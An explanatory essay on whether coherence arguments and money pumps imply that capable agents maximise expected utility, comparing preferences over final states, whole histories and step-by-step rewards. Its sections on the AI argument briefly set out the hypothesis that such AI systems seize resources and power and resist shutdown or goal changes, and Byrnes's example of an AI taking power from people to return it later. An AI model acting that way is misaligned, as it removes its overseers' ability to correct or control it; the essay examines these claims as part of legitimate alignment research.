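# Preferences over whole histories and over restricted sets of outcomes: what coherence arguments assume about what an agent cares about

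## What coherence arguments claim, and the set of outcomes they take for granted

Coherence arguments are a family of arguments in decision theory, the field that studies the reasoning behind choices. They concern agents, meaning anything that can choose between options, such as a person, a company or a computer program. They all claim that an agent whose preferences break certain rules of consistency will, in some situations, give up things it values and get nothing back. Proponents draw the stronger conclusion that an agent that never loses out in this way must act as if it maximised expected utility. That is, it must act as if it put a number on every possible result, weighted each number by the probability of that result, and took the option with the highest total.

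Researchers who worry about advanced AI became interested in these arguments because they seem to let us predict something about very capable machines without knowing how engineers will build them. The prediction depends on what the agent's preferences are about, such as the pizza on its plate or the whole course of the evening, and most people who present the arguments assume an answer without saying so.

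### The pizza circuit

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introductory essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky for the reference site Arbital, gives a standard example. Someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. A server is about to hand them a slice of mushroom pizza, and they pay a penny to get pineapple instead. Before the pineapple arrives, the server offers to swap it for onion at no extra charge, and they accept. The server then offers to swap the onion for mushroom, also for free, and they accept again. They now have the slice they started with and one penny less. If each of the three preferences is strong enough to be worth a penny, the server can charge for every swap, so a full cycle costs three cents, and nothing in the preferences prevents the cycle from repeating.

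Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning a plan for which some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own preferences. Here the alternative was to keep the mushroom slice and the penny. A person who ranked the three toppings from best to worst, in any of the six possible orders, would avoid the circuit, so the criticism does not depend on which toppings the person likes.

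The example assumes that the person would rather have the penny than not. Yudkowsky addresses this in a footnote, where he suggests that the penny can stand for the time it took to move the slices around, which the person could have spent on something else. Katja Grace addresses it differently in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). Her agent has circular preferences over apples, pears and quinces but prefers any fruit to none, so if money buys fruit, losing money means losing something the agent wants.

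### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines preferring one option to another as taking the first to be more desirable or more worth choosing. The basic relation is "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers A to B if it finds A at least as good as B but not B at least as good as A, and it is indifferent if it finds each at least as good as the other. Some economists treat preferences as nothing more than dispositions to choose, while most philosophers take them to be judgements that explain choices. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses the economists' reading in its pizza example, where an agent "locally prefers" a topping if it takes that slice when someone offers it both. The two readings can differ, since a choice shows which slice the agent took but may not show what it wanted about that slice.

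A lottery is an assignment of probabilities to outcomes, such as a three-in-four chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of a holiday in Amsterdam. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and lotteries make these numbers more than a ranking. For example, a traveller might like Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, and the traveller is indifferent between that lottery and Bangkok for certain, then Bangkok's utility is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up the scale, and the new numbers describe the same preferences.

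John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 which preferences admit this treatment. They used four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other. Asked to compare teaching two more people to read with helping two more people live to sixty, the agent has an answer, even if the answer is that they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if C is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. A traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam also ranks Cardiff above Amsterdam.
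- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. People who cross a road to pick up a $10 bill accept a minute chance of death for a small gain, so even death is not too bad to appear in an acceptable gamble.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers. Someone who prefers pineapple to mushroom also prefers a coin flip between pineapple and onion to a coin flip between mushroom and onion.

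The theorem runs as follows. Take a finite set of outcomes, and a set of lotteries over them that includes every mixture of its own members. An agent's preferences over those lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

where pₖ is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome oₖ. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

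The agent doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic. Yudkowsky illustrates this for a simpler result about consistent prices, using a hospital administrator named Robert who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. Suppose Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and never sees one in between. An observer can then describe him as valuing a life at $510,000, or equally well at $590,000, even if Robert has neither figure in mind and finds the idea of pricing a life repugnant.

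### Where the losses come in

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. An agent with circular preferences violates the transitivity axiom, so no utility function fits its choices. The theorem does not show that the agent loses anything as a result, so one could accept the violation and do without a utility function.

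Coherence arguments need a money pump to show why an agent should care about violating the axioms. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, is a thorough attempt to defend the axioms this way. It opens with a job candidate in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays so much more. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each switch of contract, and after three switches the candidate holds the original offer and is $60 poorer.

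Gustafsson points out that a candidate who knew the dean's plan could avoid this by taking the first switch and refusing the second. So he builds a pump that works on people with foresight. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep the full professorship for $20, and if they pay, the meeting is over. If they refuse, he offers the associate post for nothing. If they refuse that as well, he offers the assistant post for nothing, and a candidate who turns down all three offers keeps the full professorship for free. A candidate with foresight reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take the assistant post because they prefer it to the full professorship. Refusing the associate post therefore means ending up an assistant professor, and they prefer associate to assistant, so they would accept the second offer. That makes the first offer a choice between a full professorship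 minus $20 and an associate professorship. If having the full post rather than the associate post is worth more than $20 to them, they pay for what they could have kept for free, even though they foresaw every step.

Other axioms need different pumps. Yudkowsky's pump for independence uses a version of a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, yet also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin flip added in front. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails the player faces the original choice. In the pump, a switch starts at the $1 million option, and the player is told about the coin flip. Before the flip, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin comes up tails, the player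 now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved the player a penny on heads and two pennies on tails.

Gustafsson claims to find compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. These are philosophical arguments with disputable premises, and proving the representation theorem does not support them. Yudkowsky describes his own demonstrations in a footnote as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

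### The argument about AI

Put together, the theorem and the pumps feed an argument that writers on AI safety have made in various forms:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system will avoid sure losses, meaning strategies that cost it something it values and gain it nothing.
2. An agent that avoids sure losses acts as an expected utility maximiser.
3. Expected utility maximisers pursue goals in dangerous ways. They gather resources and power, and they resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

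The conclusion is that a sufficiently capable AI system will be dangerous unless someone takes special care to make it otherwise.

Arbital argues that capable systems avoid sure losses because the process that made them so capable will also have removed any circular behaviour that humans could spot. A system might still go in circles too subtle for people to notice, but it would then look coherent to them. Grace is more cautious about how strong the pressure towards coherence is. She argues that an agent will drop a pattern of preferences that causes losses only if it can detect the pattern, stands to lose enough to bother, sees the loss as a reason to change, and is able to change. She concludes that there is some pressure, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

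The argument from avoiding sure losses to maximising expected utility has two steps. Money pumps are supposed to show that an agent that avoids sure losses obeys the axioms, and the representation theorem shows that an agent that obeys the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Only the second step is mathematics, so some critics deny that any "coherence theorem" exists. Yudkowsky himself says that the real argument lies in a different result, the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald, which, unlike the representation theorem, is about dominated strategies. As Arbital summarises it, any strategy for acting on observations that is not dominated looks like the strategy of an agent that starts with consistent probabilities and updates them by the standard rule. But Wald's theorem takes a utility function on outcomes as given, so it doesn't help determine what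 the outcomes are.

Yudkowsky's essay ends with the suggestion that probabilities and utilities are the natural way to describe a very capable machine, and goes no further. To argue that such a machine is dangerous because it will seize resources, one also has to know what its utility function assigns numbers to.

### What the outcomes are

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem begins "Let O be a finite set of outcomes". The set can otherwise contain anything, and the proof works the same way whether its members are pizza toppings, descriptions of the world at a single moment, or whole courses of events. Other frameworks are just as permissive. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, outcomes are whatever good or bad states of affairs ultimately matter to the agent. Gustafsson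 defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about.

A theorem can leave open how outcomes are described, but a money pump can't, because it works only if the agent ends up with the same thing it had before, minus something. Whether Robert the hospital administrator has lost anything depends on that description. Suppose he moves $100,000 from a use that would save eight old people to one that saves two children. If he cares only about the number of lives, he has given up six for nothing, but if he thinks one child matters as much as five grandparents, he has done well. Yudkowsky notes that once Robert weighs lives by age, the test is whether he could have saved more people of some age without saving fewer of another, rather than whether he saved as many lives as possible.

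The Allais gambles raise the same difficulty. Preferring the certain million is consistent with independence on its own, but people violate independence if they also prefer the 45 per cent chance of $5 million to the 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this depends on how the gambles are described. A player might say that they value the feeling of certainty itself. Yudkowsky replies that such a player falls outside the expected utility formalism, but he grants that valuing the feeling is not mathematically improper. His main complaint is that a minute of comfort is a poor thing to care about with millions of dollars at stake. That may be good advice about what to value, but coherence arguments were supposed to leave that to the agent.

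The person in the pizza circuit could make the same move. The charge against them treats each outcome as a slice and a sum of money, and on that description they have paid a penny for nothing. But if their preferences are about the whole evening, an evening with three swaps is a different outcome from an evening spent holding one slice of mushroom pizza, and they may think it well worth a penny. Grace, following the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, notes that this extends to any behaviour, since an agent could always have a utility function that ranks what it actually did above everything else. Gustafsson accepts that if there is no limit on how finely one may distinguish outcomes, no sequence of choices would count against an agent. The swaps and the missing penny are the same on either description, so the charge depends on whether anything makes it right to describe the outcomes as pizzas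 rather than as evenings.

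## World states, whole histories and features of histories

Whether the diner in the pizza circuit wasted a penny or bought an entertaining evening depends on what counts as an outcome, and some notation makes the candidates easier to compare. A history is a sequence

h = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T),

where s₀ is the state of the world at the start, a₀ is the agent's first action, s₁ is the state that follows, and so on up to the final state s_T. A function q sends each history to an outcome, and a function v gives each outcome a number. The agent's utility for a history is then

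U(h) = v(q(h)).

Where chance plays a part, the agent ranks its options by the expected value of U.

If q(h) = h, every history is a separate outcome, and the agent may care about any detail of what happened. If q(h) = s_T, the agent can care only about the final state. Between these, q can pick out a feature, meaning a property that groups many histories together, such as how many times the waiter went to the kitchen. Two histories with the same outcome get the same utility whatever v is, so choosing q determines in advance which differences between histories the agent must be indifferent to.

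For example, suppose the server comes to the table three times. Each time, the diner can keep their slice or swap it for the next one in the order mushroom, pineapple, onion and back to mushroom. They start with mushroom, swaps are free, and nothing happens by chance. Two actions at each of three steps give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 histories, and there are 8! = 40,320 ways to rank them without ties.

| What q picks out | Outcomes | Rankings without ties |
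|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 8 | 40,320 |
| The number of swaps | 4 | 24 |
| The final slice | 3 | 6 |

A diner who swaps three times ends up with mushroom, and so does one who never swaps. If only the final slice counts, these two evenings tie in all six rankings. Each of the eight histories comes top in 5,040 of the 40,320 possible rankings when whole histories count. With ten visits from the server, there are 1,024 histories and the number of ways to rank them has 2,640 digits, but there are still only six ways to rank the final slices.

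### Ngo's two definitions of coherent behaviour

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) begins with a mismatch between von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and the prediction that capable AI systems will look coherent. The theorem's axioms apply to an agent's preferences at one moment, including preferences between options it will never face, whereas the prediction is about behaviour that people observe over time. Connecting the two requires a definition of coherence for a stretch of behaviour, and Ngo offers two.

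In the state definition, outcomes are snapshots of the universe at a single instant. An agent behaves coherently if some utility function over states explains all its choices, where the value of a state is a fixed amount for being in it plus the expected value of the best course of action from there:

V(s) = r(s) + max E[V(s′)].

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s. Unlike with q(h) = s_T, every state along the way contributes something, but each contributes the same amount however the agent got there.

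Under the history definition, an outcome is a complete way the universe could play out from beginning to end. As Shah points out, an agent could then rank the history containing what it actually did above all others, so no set of observed choices is incoherent.

Ngo applies both definitions to a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller could have stayed in any of the three cities, the trip is incoherent under the state definition, because the traveller would have to prefer San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley. Under the history definition, the traveller may simply like travelling in a circle. Yudkowsky treats such a trip as a mistake, so Ngo infers that he means preferences over states. No coherence theorem requires preferences to be defined that way,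 and Ngo knows of no compelling argument that highly optimised agents will care about states rather than histories.

Ngo thinks the state definition also excludes goals that seem reasonable. Suppose you hope to write a book that will have a reader in each of the next thousand years. Records of earlier readers may be missing or falsified, so the state of the world at a single moment may not be enough to determine whether you succeeded. Ngo credits Shah with another example, a musician who wants to play a great song in its entirety and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo adds that people who follow moral rules, or who try to act as a virtuous person would, are better described as caring about histories than about states, and that almost everyone does this some of the time.

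These goals depend on a long stretch of time, but not on its fine details. In the notation above, the book goal needs a q with only two values, one for histories with a reader every year and one for all others. An agent with this goal can fail by its own standard in many ways. So an agent can care about the past without caring about every detail of it, and preferences can be chosen to excuse any behaviour only when they can depend on that detail.

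Ngo's other main objection is that states can be very detailed too. The traveller never returns to exactly the same San Francisco, because they are slightly older, they remember the trip, they may have a sunburn, and the sun has moved. If F is the state they left and F′ the state they came back to, then F and F′ are different outcomes, and preferring F′ to Berkeley, Berkeley to San Jose and San Jose to F is not circular. The same reasoning applies to any series of choices, so none counts as incoherent under the state definition either.

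People ignore these small differences in everyday life. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, Ngo would call their preferences incoherent, even though they now have an ice cream and the memory of having refused one. The axioms also allow an agent to care a great deal about the exact pattern of static on a television, though Ngo assumes that nobody does. Leaving memories out of the state doesn't fix the problem, because an agent that visits a bad place to learn something and then returns would look as if it had gone in a circle for nothing.

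Ngo concludes that the claim about AI has content only if one groups states by the features that humans consider important and leaves out features that stretch over time. He thinks the standard arguments no longer apply then, and would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about "goal-directedness", Shah's openly informal term for acting to bring about particular results. In a note added later to the essay, Ngo says he is no longer confident that his two definitions are useful, though he stands by its general argument. That doubt doesn't affect the point about F and F′, which relies only on the observation that a full description of the world never repeats.

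### Preferences over future states, and all the others

The book and the song suggest that preferences can also be sorted by when the things an agent cares about happen. Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), separates preferences over future states from every other kind. An agent with preferences over future states chooses between courses of action by what the world will be like after it has finished acting, and typically long after. With any other kind of preference, its choice can also depend on what happens along the way. Byrnes's example is a restaurant customer who has no preference about pizza but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen.

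Preferences over future states can concern more than one moment. In a reply to a commenter, Byrnes says that an agent that cares what the universe is like in both 3000 and 4000 still has preferences purely over future states, as long as the time during which it acts plays no big role. In the notation above, q can keep many states, but it discards those that occur while the agent carries out its plan.

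Byrnes originally called the other category "preferences over trajectories", using "trajectory" to mean a history. He intended the phrase to cover any preference. For example, he would describe a rule against turning left at this moment as a ranking in which all histories where he turns left tie for last place and all the rest tie for first. But one commenter objected that a history is still something that happens in the physical world, so an agent that ranks histories cares about consequences in the purest sense. Because commenters were confused about what he meant, Byrnes replaced the phrase with "any other kind of preference".

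The new phrase is also broader, because some preferences aren't about what actually happens. Another comment on Byrnes's essay is about preferences over policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation it might meet. The commenter counts such a preference as consequentialist if it has the form u(π) = v(d(π)), where π is the policy and d(π) is the history that results from following it. This is the same construction as U(h) = v(q(h)), applied to policies instead of histories. A preference for a particular number inside a neural network to be as high as possible doesn't fit this form, because two networks could produce the same history and differ in that number. A preference about what the agent would have done in other circumstances doesn't fit either.

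Byrnes drew the distinction because he was thinking about AI systems that let people switch them off or change their goals. He contrasts the goal that humans eventually end up in control with the goal that humans remain in control. A plan that takes power from people and gives it back much later satisfies the first goal but not the second. Only the first goal is purely about future states. Byrnes thinks an AI system could have both kinds of goals, as people do.

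### Records of the past

Several of Byrnes's commenters doubted that states and histories can be sharply distinguished, since the present contains records of the past. One of them imagined a world with a logbook that records every event as it happens. An agent could then satisfy a preference about the past by caring only about the logbook's contents in the far future. If a slip of paper on the diner's table likewise records every keep and every swap, there are eight possible final states instead of three, and 40,320 ways to rank them.

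Byrnes replies with two extreme cases. If the agent can tamper with the logbook, it will, and it will look like an agent pursuing a future result. If nobody can tamper with it, he thinks it is more helpful to say that the agent has preferences over histories and that the logbook is an implementation detail. The commenter thinks our world is closer to the second case, because it has too many records for anyone to secretly alter them all consistently. This is plausible for recent events, but less so for distant ones, such as who was reading a certain book nine hundred years ago.

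If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact present state of the universe in principle determines everything that came before, so any preference over histories could be restated as a preference over states. Ngo answers that predictions about AI shouldn't depend on such low-level features of physics, and that if the objection does hold, preferences over states have all the same problems as preferences over histories. Byrnes calls the equivalence an irrelevant technicality, because a preference for telling the truth right now would have to become an unfathomably complicated preference about the arrangement of atoms at some later date.

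The commenter with the logbook also points out that we can choose how long a state lasts. A pupil planning a school day may treat history class as a single state and try to end up there, or may care about how the lessons and breaks are spread over the day. But when the same pupil thinks about the history taught in that class, the states are periods like the Iron Age, and dividing one day into several states would be absurd.

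### Rewards that add up step by step

Reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible, normally uses a class of utility functions between the two extremes. The utility of a history is a sum with one term per step:

U(h) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes later rewards count for less. The reward r is "Markov" if it depends only on the current step.

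Preferences over final states are the special case in which every reward before the last step is zero. Preferences over whole histories are more general. Suppose one diner swaps at the first visit and keeps at the second, while another keeps and then swaps. Both hold pineapple with one visit left. Under a Markov reward they face the same comparison, so if the first prefers to keep the pineapple, the second does too. That condition alone excludes half of the 40,320 rankings.

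It still allows the full circuit, because a reward of one point per swap makes three swaps the best evening available. If the reward depends only on the slice the diner holds after each visit, the circuit is never the single best option, because the diner does at least as well by stopping at their favourite slice when they reach it. So the charge of waste depends here on the decision to give actions no reward of their own.

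Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, investigate which tasks a Markov reward can describe. They imagine a designer who has a task in mind and gives a reward to a learner, who maximises it. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of histories of a fixed length. The policies here choose an action from the current state alone. The researchers prove that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can describe.

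One such case has two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to use a different action in each state. She accepts either action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right, or the reverse. Suppose some reward makes both policies optimal. Then both actions are optimal in each state, so taking action 1 in both states is also optimal, as is taking action 2 in both, and Alice wanted to exclude those policies. The same kind of problem arises for the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

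Abel and colleagues also checked how common such cases are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal. Alice's two-state task is nevertheless easy to state as a feature of histories, since q only has to record whether Bob's two actions differed. Additive reward therefore excludes some very coarse preferences as well as fine ones.

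Several rewards used together can express more than a single reward can. Miura, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), shows that for any set of policies of this type, some reward with several components picks out that set. But Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that expressing more in this way means violating at least one of the axioms they use to characterise ordinary single-number rewards.

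The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out what has to be true of an agent's preferences for this to hold. They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility function u over histories, and it is easy to turn u into a reward. At each step, pay the agent the change in utility,

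r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where t is the new step and h·t is the history so far with t added at the end. With the utility of the empty history set to zero, the payments add up to the utility of the whole history. But to work out each payment, someone has to remember everything that has happened, so the reward isn't Markov in general.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two different continuations, A and B. In terms of utility, it requires

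u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that can vary from step to step. Suppose γ(t) = 1 and a coin flip decides whether you spend the evening at a concert or at the dentist. You have to add a bus ride before one of the two, and the axiom says that you don't care which. The researchers prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if utility has the form

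u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

which is a reward for the current step plus the discounted utility of the rest.

The fifth axiom allows an earlier step to weaken a preference about what comes later, even to zero, but not to reverse it. Alice's task breaks this rule because she wants action 2 on the right if Bob took action 1 on the left, and action 1 if he took action 2.

Ngo's thousand-year book is easier to accommodate, though not with a fixed discount. If there are only two years and all failures are equally bad, a reader in the second year adds nothing when nobody read the book in the first. With a fixed discount, that reader would also add nothing after a successful first year, so success would be worth no more than failure. If the discount can vary, a year without a reader can get a discount of zero, so that nothing afterwards counts, and a reader in the final year can earn the only reward.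 Each step then has to include the year and whether anyone read the book that year, but not a record of earlier years.

When the fifth axiom fails, adding more of the past to the state can often restore it. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants high rewards but dislikes variation. It first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward function produces this behaviour unless the state includes the first reward. Including it is a small version of adding a logbook.

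An agent can satisfy all four of the original axioms and still violate the fifth. The agent that dislikes variation does so if its outcomes are whole histories and its utility is highest when the total is 1. The money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence give this agent no reason to change, so someone who expects advanced AI systems to maximise a sum of step-by-step rewards needs a separate argument.

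## What counts as being exploited

Saying that the server exploited the diner in the pizza circuit could mean that the diner lost a penny, which most onlookers value; that the diner followed a dominated strategy, and so did worse by their own preferences than they could have; or that the diner scored badly on a measure that another person applies to them. These usually coincide, because most diners like money and most onlookers assume that they do, but with a small change to the example, some can be true without the others.

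Suppose a food writer at the next table gives each diner a point for every different topping they order. One diner has circular preferences over toppings and likes money. Two others don't care about toppings but would happily pay a penny to make the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen.

| Diner | Loses a penny | Dominated by own preferences | Low score from the food writer |
|---|---|---|---|
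| Has circular preferences, completes the circuit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enjoys the waiter's trips, completes the circuit | Yes | No | No |
| Enjoys the waiter's trips, keeps the first slice | No | Yes | Yes |

The diner in the bottom row goes home with the penny but misses some entertainment that they would gladly have paid for. An onlooker who counts only money would not notice this loss. The food writer's scores depend neither on the money nor on what the diners wanted.

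Money pumps are meant to expose dominated strategies. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, the philosopher Tom Dougherty describes the usual argument as one in which the agent ends up financially worse off and "better off in no respect". An agent that loses a penny is financially worse off, but it may still be better off in some other respect. An agent can also be exploited without anyone else gaining. If the penny stands for wasted time, as Yudkowsky suggests, nobody else receives the time the agent loses.

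### What a money pump assumes

Four premises turn the circuit into a loss by the diner's own preferences:

- Willingness to pay: the diner strictly prefers each new slice to the one it replaces, by enough to pay whatever the server charges.
- Same outcome: the mushroom slice at the end is the same outcome as the mushroom slice that the diner gave up at the start.
- Value of money: the diner would always rather have a penny more, other things being equal.
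- Fixed preferences: the diner's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last.

Together, these mean that the diner finishes with what they started with, minus a penny, and that all evening they preferred the starting position to this one. The pump also relies on the diner accepting each offer as it comes, without considering past or future offers.

The argument requires little willingness to pay. In Arbital's version, only the first preference has to be worth a penny, because the remaining swaps are free. But *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a forum post, argues that an agent could have circular preferences too faint to charge for. If a penny is too much, whoever offers the swaps could ask for a smaller payment, or for a small chance of having to pay. The post points out that arbitrarily small payments and chances need not exist, since someone needs a physical way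 to generate the chances. This objection covers only very faint preferences, and an agent that has them loses very little anyway.

The economists Block and Barnett (2012), in *Transitivity and the Money Pump*, object to the assumption that preferences stay fixed. They argue that tastes may change between one choice and the next. A diner who stops wanting pineapple while waiting for it has spent a penny without ever having had circular preferences. The objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's diner, who declares all three preferences at once. But someone who sees only the purchases may be unable to tell circular preferences from a change of taste.

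### The restaurant customer and the traveller

The customer who enjoys the waiter's trips comes from Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. In his version, each swap costs a cent, and he describes the customer as buying "cheap entertainment". If the customer values each trip at ten cents, three trips cost three cents and leave them 27 cents better off.

Only the same-outcome premise fails. The customer values each swap at more than its price, would rather keep the cents if the trips were free, and doesn't change their mind during the evening. But they don't regard mushroom pizza after three trips to the kitchen as the same outcome as mushroom pizza after none.

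If the server describes outcomes only as slices and sums of money, the same-outcome premise holds, but the customer no longer has a reason to pay for any of the swaps, because they are indifferent between slices. Taking the customer's time instead of their money doesn't help either, because they came to spend time watching the waiter.

This customer can still waste money. If the waiter would have made the same trips for free, paying for them is a dominated strategy. Caring about what happens during the evening doesn't protect an agent from every loss, if we hold fixed what the agent cares about.

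In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay for AI Impacts, Grace (2021) gives a more ordinary example. A traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, and the airline boasts of having money-pumped them. The traveller isn't worried, because they wanted to visit Paris and come back. If each flight costs $200 and the visit is worth $700 to them, they end up $300 better off than if they had stayed at home.

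Here too the same-outcome premise fails, since being at home after a visit to Paris is different from being at home without one. Unlike the restaurant customer, the traveller cares about the things they exchange, which are places, but they also care about how long they spend in each and in what order. A comment on the forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* suggests treating the objects of preference as "stay in this state indefinitely" or "be in this state for a while and then in that one". An agent with preferences of this kind can be rational under orthodox decision theory even if it pays every time it completes the cycle.

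Another traveller might buy the same tickets, the first intending to stay in Paris for good and the second after becoming homesick. In their case, the assumption of fixed preferences fails. If the only outcomes are the two places, no fixed preferences could explain both purchases, because nobody can strictly prefer Paris to home and home to Paris at the same time. The airline can therefore tell from the tickets that one of its assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

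### Whether an incoherent agent loses by its own standard

The customer and the traveller escape the charge because their preferences were never circular. The original diner's preferences are. Write M, P and O for the mushroom, pineapple and onion slices, and let X ≺ Y mean that the diner prefers Y to X. When the first swap costs a penny and the others are free, the diner's preferences run

M ≺ P − 1¢ ≺ O − 1¢ ≺ M − 1¢ ≺ M.

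The first three comparisons are the swaps, and the last is the preference for having the penny. Critics of the diner rely on the last, and Grace asks why it should count for more than the others. The diner lost a penny through a series of changes that they liked, so why should they reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements? In a footnote to the Paris essay, Grace says it isn't clear to her that a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, although the essay assumes that it would.

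Commenters on the forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* had a similar disagreement. One argued that the agent trades because it gains something from every trade. Another replied that in a real money pump the agent gives back everything it gains and ends up with strictly less, even counting intangible things. A further comment suggested that if fleeting pleasures are real gains, people's circular preferences might not count as circular. If the diner enjoys each upgrade and keeps that enjoyment, the diner ends the evening with mushroom pizza, one penny less and three small pleasures, so the same-outcome premise fails. Grace's question is harder to answer for a diner who gets nothing from a swap except the slice.

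One reply is that circular preferences don't give this diner a standard for doing well either. If all three slices are free, whichever one the diner picks, there is another it prefers: pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. So the evening didn't necessarily go well just because the diner liked every trade. Yudkowsky similarly claims that we can sensibly see an agent as doing as well as possible at something only if we can see it as placing consistent values on what it wants. Grace herself doubts that "preferences" is the right word for attitudes that don't rank outcomes, and is inclined to speak instead of decision criteria, such as "given X and Y, choose X".

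The reply shows that the diner can't claim to have done well, but it doesn't give them a reason to change. Grace also worries that a single inconsistency can spread. Suppose an agent values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. It would sell one apple for $2 and buy two apples at $1 each with the money, so by its own valuations one apple is as good as two. Repeating this makes one apple as good as four. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth both one apple and two. An agent that can justify any price this way can justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. Grace observes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to value everything equally, and that people seem to become more coherent over time. She would like an account of the practical pressures that make this happen.

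Yudkowsky's example of a fruit trader suggests part of an answer. The trader starts with eight apples and one orange, and swaps the eight apples for two oranges. She then trades one orange for two apples and another for three, which leaves her with five apples and one orange. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples, and the second only if it is worth at most two. We can tell that she is worse off without knowing the right exchange rate, assuming only that she would rather have the three apples she lost.

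Formally, her wish for more apples is one preference in a circle, like the diner's wish for the penny. The circle doesn't determine which preference to give up. But most people who saw the whole circle would give up a preference between toppings before they gave up wanting money, since money also buys things unrelated to pizza. An agent that would make the same choice has a reason to do so, and that reason comes from its other preferences rather than from the circle alone.

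Whether an agent is in this position depends on what is going on inside it. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. She expects the second couple to resolve the conflict eventually and drive off.

She makes the same point about an imaginary AI assistant dealing with a gym. The assistant may want its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, but weigh these differently from one comparison to the next. In that case it has a reason to change, even if an observer could explain its purchases by supposing that it likes gym costs whose prime factors have a large sum.

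### Bales on whether AI will avoid exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales uses "exploitation" to mean falling for a money pump in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. Riley Harris, summarising the paper, sets out three claims that would together let us predict how AI systems will behave: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what expected utility maximisers do. Bales argues that all three claims are false.

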